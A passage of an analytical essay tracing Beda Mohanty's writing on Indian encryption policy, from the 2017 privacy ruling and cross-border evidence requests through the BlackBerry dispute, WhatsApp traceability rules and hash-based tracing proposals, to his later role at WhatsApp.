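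Mohanty expected a ruling within a year, and it came on 24 August 2017, when nine judges unanimously recognised privacy as a fundamental right in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. An intrusion on privacy must now have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim. A 90-day plaintext rule would probably fail the proportionality test because it would burden a vast number of innocent people to catch a few criminals. This privacy argument is better than one based on self-incrimination because it also protects people who have not been accused of a crime.

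The ruling didn't strike down India's interception laws. The Observer Research Foundation's *India-US data sharing for law enforcement* (2019) suggested that interception approved only by officials might not be "necessary and proportionate", but Parliament kept the old conditions for interception when it replaced the Telegraph Act in 2023.

### "Hitting Refresh" and evidence held in the United States

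In the encryption paper, Mohanty had warned that foreign companies would reject Indian demands for data that conflicted with their home countries' laws, as already happened under mutual legal assistance treaties. He returned to the problem with Madhulika Srikumar in *Hitting Refresh*, which ORF published on 9 August 2017, two weeks before the privacy ruling. They started from ideas raised at an ORF consultation and interviewed Indian investigating agencies, policymakers and communications companies. They wanted to examine from India's side a system that most analysts already considered broken, and they proposed short-term and long-term reforms.

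The main fault they found in India was a lack of capacity. According to ORF's August 2017 treaty report, as quoted by Sinha and colleagues, the police lack adequate training in drafting requests, and the offices that review them are often understaffed and unable to check them properly against the treaty. Training and official circulars had not solved this. Sinha and colleagues list language errors and wrongly completed forms among the common mistakes, which force the process to start again.

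The treaty, in force since 2005, doesn't help officers much. Sinha and colleagues point out that it requires a description of the investigation and the evidence but doesn't specifically require account names, relevant dates or internet addresses. An officer could follow it closely and still send a request that an American prosecutor can't use. Sinha and colleagues suggest more staff at the Home Ministry, deadlines for each department and a web portal for submitting requests. They also object that only prosecutors, not the accused, can use the treaty to obtain evidence.

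Better drafting would prevent some rejections but wouldn't remove the American legal requirements. Swire, Kennedy-Mayo and Jayakumar (2020), in *India's Access to Criminal Evidence in the U.S.*, give the example of a crime in Delhi in which both the perpetrator and the victim are in the city. If the evidence is in emails held by an American company, US law still requires probable cause, meaning good reason to believe that a crime occurred and that the search will find evidence of it. The company can voluntarily give Indian police basic subscriber information, but not the contents of messages.

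To get the contents, the police apply to the Home Ministry, which sends the request to the US Justice Department. A prosecutor takes it to a federal judge, who can order the company to produce the data. The Justice Department reviews the data and returns it through the Home Ministry. Swire and colleagues say the process takes at least ten months on average, while the Observer Research Foundation cites an Indian estimate of three years and four months. With such delays, many police forces may not bother to apply.

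In March 2018, seven months after *Hitting Refresh*, the US Congress created an alternative by passing the CLOUD Act. If a country signs an agreement with the United States, its investigators can ask American companies directly for the contents of messages. Srikumar proposed such an agreement for India in a 2019 ORF report, written with Swire and two other new co-authors but not Mohanty. A judge or another independent authority would have to oversee each request, which is close to what Mohanty had wanted for decryption. Swire and colleagues thought India could meet this condition without changing its law, because the police could already ask a court to order the production of documents. They also expected resistance in India to periodic American reviews and to giving American agencies reciprocal access to Indians' data.

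In 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs is still India's central authority for treaty requests, which its Internal Security-II Division handles. The ministry's *Comprehensive Guidelines for investigation abroad and issue of Letters Rogatory* (2019) cover both treaty requests and letters rogatory, in which a court in one country asks a court in another for help. Investigators can first request that the company preserve the data. According to UNODC's *eEvidence Country Fiche INDIA*, preservation lasts 90 days, after which investigators must renew the request every 60 days. If the evidence takes ten months to arrive, they will have to renew it four times.

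## Message tracing and the move to WhatsApp, 2018 onward

Rumours on WhatsApp were leading to killings, and by 2018 the Indian government had begun to demand that the company identify who had started them. Mohanty covered the dispute in *The Encryption Debate in India*, his 2019 brief for a working group on encryption convened by the Carnegie Endowment and Princeton University. He thought regulation was imminent, though its form was undecided. He also thought the government was leaning towards making American technology companies respond to the police, even if that made communications less secure.

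The brief is mostly a history and doesn't recommend a policy. It is better on the law than his 2016 paper because it covers section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which he had overlooked, and the decryption rules of 2009. Under those rules an order can cover a "class of persons" or "any subject matter", and Mohanty feared that officials could use such orders to target minorities. But a company has to help only as far as it can, and only if it controls the decryption keys, so he inferred that end-to-end encrypted services were exempt. The government therefore probably couldn't use this broad power against WhatsApp, which over 200 million Indians used.

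### BlackBerry, 2007 to 2012

Mohanty's main precedent was India's dispute with Research in Motion, the maker of BlackBerry phones. On 31 December 2007 the Department of Telecommunications asked the company to stop its services in India because the department couldn't monitor messages on the phones. The government threatened to have telecom operators cut BlackBerry off unless the company made interception possible. Pressure grew when it emerged that the 2008 Mumbai attackers had used BlackBerrys to stay in touch with their handlers in Pakistan.

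The Intelligence Bureau rejected compromises such as weakening the phones' 256-bit encryption. Mohanty writes that it did so because weaker encryption could harm users' privacy, which is an odd explanation because the government later demanded the encryption keys and servers in India. In 2010 the company agreed to locate servers in India, and in 2012 it agreed to give the police the plaintext of BlackBerry Messenger messages.

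Mohanty concluded that the government could make a service less secure by privately pressuring its operator. That seems right, but he is less convincing when he suggests that the episode may have contributed to BlackBerry's decline, because the company was losing customers to the iPhone and Android worldwide. He also doesn't discuss why the precedent applies less well to WhatsApp. Research in Motion could produce the plaintext once it agreed to, but WhatsApp doesn't have its users' keys, so the government would have to make it redesign the service.

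### The mob killings and the 2018 draft rules

Mohanty reported that mobs stirred up by WhatsApp forwards had killed about thirty people in two years. *Understanding the Encryption Debate in India* (Burman and Jha, 2021), a Carnegie India paper partly funded by WhatsApp, gives a figure of thirty-four deaths across nine states. The forwards used edited videos and images to warn of child abductors nearby, and whole communities became suspicious of outsiders. Mohanty thought the government had failed to make arrests and keep order and had chosen to blame encryption, though he gave no figures on arrests.

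The government demanded traceability, the ability to identify who first sent a message. WhatsApp refused, but it labelled forwarded messages and stopped users from forwarding a message to more than five people at a time. On 24 December 2018, a few months before a general election, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published draft rules that would require intermediaries to trace the originator of any information when an authorised government agency ordered it. In Indian law, "intermediaries" include internet providers as well as messaging platforms.

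Mohanty doesn't ask whether tracing would have prevented the killings. Tracing might deter some people from inventing rumours, but the police can use it only after they learn of a message, and by then a mob may have formed. Limits on forwarding at least slow a rumour as it spreads. Tracing could also lead the police to the wrong person. In Trisha Ray's 2021 update to the brief, an unnamed official complains that people make content on one platform, such as TikTok, and circulate it on another, such as WhatsApp. The first person to post a video on WhatsApp may therefore have had nothing to do with making it.

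### Whether tracing breaks encryption

To trace a message, a company has to follow its forwards back to the person who wrote the text or first uploaded the file. Mohanty argued that this is "not technologically feasible" for an end-to-end encrypted service because the company can't see what the messages contain. When someone forwards a text, the phone encrypts it again for the new recipient, and the company can't tell that the two encrypted messages have the same content. He also cited an international coalition of civil society groups and security researchers, who believed that some companies would have to weaken their encryption, add backdoors or abandon end-to-end encryption to comply.

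The government replied that it wanted only to identify senders. In a 2018 statement quoted by Burman and Jha, the minister for electronics and information technology said "we don't talk of decrypting the messages". He wanted the location and identity of the original sender when a message provoked violence or other serious crimes. An unnamed official said in 2019 that identifying the sender "doesn't require rocket science".

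In March 2021, according to Ray, two officials suggested that services could assign a "hash constant" to each message. A hash function turns a message into a short string of fixed length. The same message always produces the same string, and recovering an unknown message from its string is impractical unless the message is easy to guess.

The officials' proposal gave few details, but in the simplest version each phone would send the message's fingerprint, H(m), alongside the encrypted message, and the company would store the fingerprint with the sender's name and the time. When the police brought in a copy of a rumour, the company would compute its fingerprint and look up the first account to send it, without decrypting anything.

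Mohanty's claim that tracing isn't feasible is therefore too strong. He was right about WhatsApp as it then worked, but the company could have rebuilt its service to keep such records. A large technology company could also easily store the fingerprints. WhatsApp was delivering more than 100 billion messages a day by October 2021, according to Mohanty's remarks in *Past as Prologue* (2021), Silicon Flatirons' transcript of a University of Colorado event. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints would take up about 3.2 terabytes a day.

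The main problem is that anyone with access to the records could take a political leaflet, compute its fingerprint and get a list of everyone who had sent it. Short messages would be even more exposed, because a computer could guess millions of likely ones and check each against the records. Burman and Jha report the companies' argument that they would have to track every message, since they can't predict which ones the government will ask about. Messages would still be encrypted, but users would lose much of the confidentiality that encryption gives them.

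The method would also be easy to evade. Changing one letter of a text, or saving a video at a different quality, produces a completely different fingerprint. Someone spreading a rumour could alter it slightly with each batch, and each version would appear in the records as new. A person who innocently cropped a picture before passing it on could look like its originator.

A member of India's National Security Advisory Board also argued that messaging services could trace messages. According to Burman and Jha, critics replied that his proposal ignored how end-to-end encryption works and would make it harder to attribute messages correctly. Critics also warned that a third party would be able to see when a user was sending a message.

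Two industry bodies, NASSCOM and the Data Security Council of India, suggested in September 2020 that each device should store its own decryption key, which the police could use if they lawfully seized the device. That would help investigators read a suspect's phone but not find an unknown sender.

The telecom regulator warned the same month that requiring access to readable messages might force services to change their whole architecture and leave users with less protection. The warning was awkward for the government, but it didn't really answer the argument that tracing can work without readable messages. The government was right that tracing is different from decryption, but wrong to imply that users would therefore lose little privacy.

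### The 2021 rules and WhatsApp's lawsuit

The government issued the final rules in February 2021. The tracing requirement, in Rule 4(2), is narrower than in the 2018 draft. It applies only to services that are mainly for messaging and have at least five million registered users in India, and only to serious crimes listed in the rules. A service must be able to identify a message's "first originator" but doesn't have to provide the message's contents. An order to trace a message must come with a copy of it.

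Either a court or an official acting under section 69 can issue the order, so the police still don't need a judge. Ray cites the Software Freedom Law Center's objection that section 69 lacks adequate safeguards. Mohanty has made a similar complaint about interception since he was a student. The rule also gets around the limit in the 2009 decryption rules. A company without the keys may not have to decrypt a message, but it must now be able to identify who first sent it.

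Mohanty was therefore right about where policy was heading, though what he called "imminent" took 21 months. The forecast wasn't difficult, since the draft had been public for five months when his brief came out. He also worried that the government might revive the National Encryption Policy it had withdrawn in 2015, because a draft e-commerce policy called for fast-tracking it. The government had not revived it by March 2021, when Ray found that India still had only separate guidelines for particular sectors.

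WhatsApp sued the Indian government in May 2021, as Platformer's *Q&A with WhatsApp's Will Cathcart* recounts. The case was still pending in the Delhi High Court more than five years later, according to Naregal's *Can India Force WhatsApp To Break End-To- End Encryption?* (8 August 2026). Naregal looks for an answer in *Podchasov v. Russia*, in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2024 against Russia's demand that Telegram help decrypt users' messages. That judgment doesn't bind Indian courts, and the government can reply that it is asking for tracing, not decryption. The comparison is still useful because the European court objected to weakening everyone's security to investigate a few people, and mass records of message fingerprints raise a similar problem.

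The wider rules remain in use. LiveLaw (2026), a legal news site, reported that on 19 November 2026 the Delhi High Court asked for responses to the site's own petition over two Instagram reels that had been restricted in India. The petition also challenges mandatory automated blocking under the rules, but it doesn't concern tracing.

Apart from tracing messages, the government can also block a messaging service entirely. On 16 June 2026 it blocked Telegram for six days, and the Delhi High Court upheld the ban on 19 June. Narayan (2026), in *No Safe Harbour*, puts the number of Indians affected at 150 million. Singh (2026), in *From Post To Platform*, finds the ruling defensible on the text of the statute but thinks it sets no limit on the power to block an entire platform. The ban used a separate power to block content, but it makes the BlackBerry episode more relevant, because a government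 that can lawfully shut down a messaging service has a lot of leverage over its design, whatever the court decides about Rule 4(2).

### Michigan and WhatsApp

When the brief came out in May 2019, Mohanty was still at ORF and about to start graduate study at the University of Michigan Law School as a Grotius Fellow. He later received a master's degree in law there, according to Silicon Flatirons' undated profile, *Beda Mohanty*, which doesn't give the year of the degree.

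The Grotius Fellowship was a scholarship, not a research job. According to Lancaster University Ghana, one of whose graduates also won it, the fellowship was named after Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist often regarded as the father of modern international law. Several master's students and research scholars received it. Michigan has since renamed the awards the Michigan International and Comparative Law Scholarships. According to LLM Guide, the amounts depend on academic merit and financial need. Students in any area of law can receive one, so the award doesn't show that Mohanty specialised in international law.

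He then became a public policy manager at WhatsApp, where, according to his profile, he worked on "global policy engagement in defense of privacy and encryption". His starting date is unknown, but he held the post by 7 October 2021, when Silicon Flatirons, a law and technology centre at the University of Colorado, listed him under that title for a panel on the history of encryption debates. No later post is known, but he may have left WhatsApp since, as the panel is the last dated evidence of his employment.

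As far as the record shows, he criticised traceability in the 2019 brief before he had any job at WhatsApp, so he was not defending his employer. By contrast, he spoke on the 2021 panel as a WhatsApp manager while the company was suing the Indian government.

In the Silicon Flatirons discussion, he classed traceability with laws that formally leave encryption alone but require "a technical solution that has the same effect" as breaking it. This is a better argument than the one in his brief, because it doesn't depend on tracing being impossible. He put client-side scanning, where software checks messages on the user's device, in the same group. He also worried about laws that make encrypted services liable for harm on their platforms.

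Mohanty argued that companies can deal with a lot of abuse without reading messages. According to the Silicon Flatirons transcript, he said that WhatsApp banned around 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child sexual abuse material, using user reports and unencrypted information such as profile pictures and group details. The bans show that a company can act against abuse despite encryption, but not how much abuse it misses. A student in the audience pointed out that metadata can also be very revealing. Mohanty opposed any requirement for companies to share it directly with governments, though in 2016 he had counted police access to metadata as a benefit of keeping foreign services in India. The two positions are compatible if he objected only to automatic sharing, not to individual legal requests, but he didn't say so.

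His views on special access for the police are harder to reconcile. He complained on the panel that "every two or three years there is a rediscovery of fire", when somebody believes they have found a way to provide both privacy and access. He wanted researchers to group these proposals together to show that critics had already answered them. Two years later, *Considering India's Encryption Policy Dilemma* (Burman, 2023) examined another set of proposed solutions. But Mohanty had himself recommended a proposal of the kind he criticised, "cryptographic envelopes", in 2016. He didn't mention them on the panel, and he has not explained in any known work whether he changed his mind.
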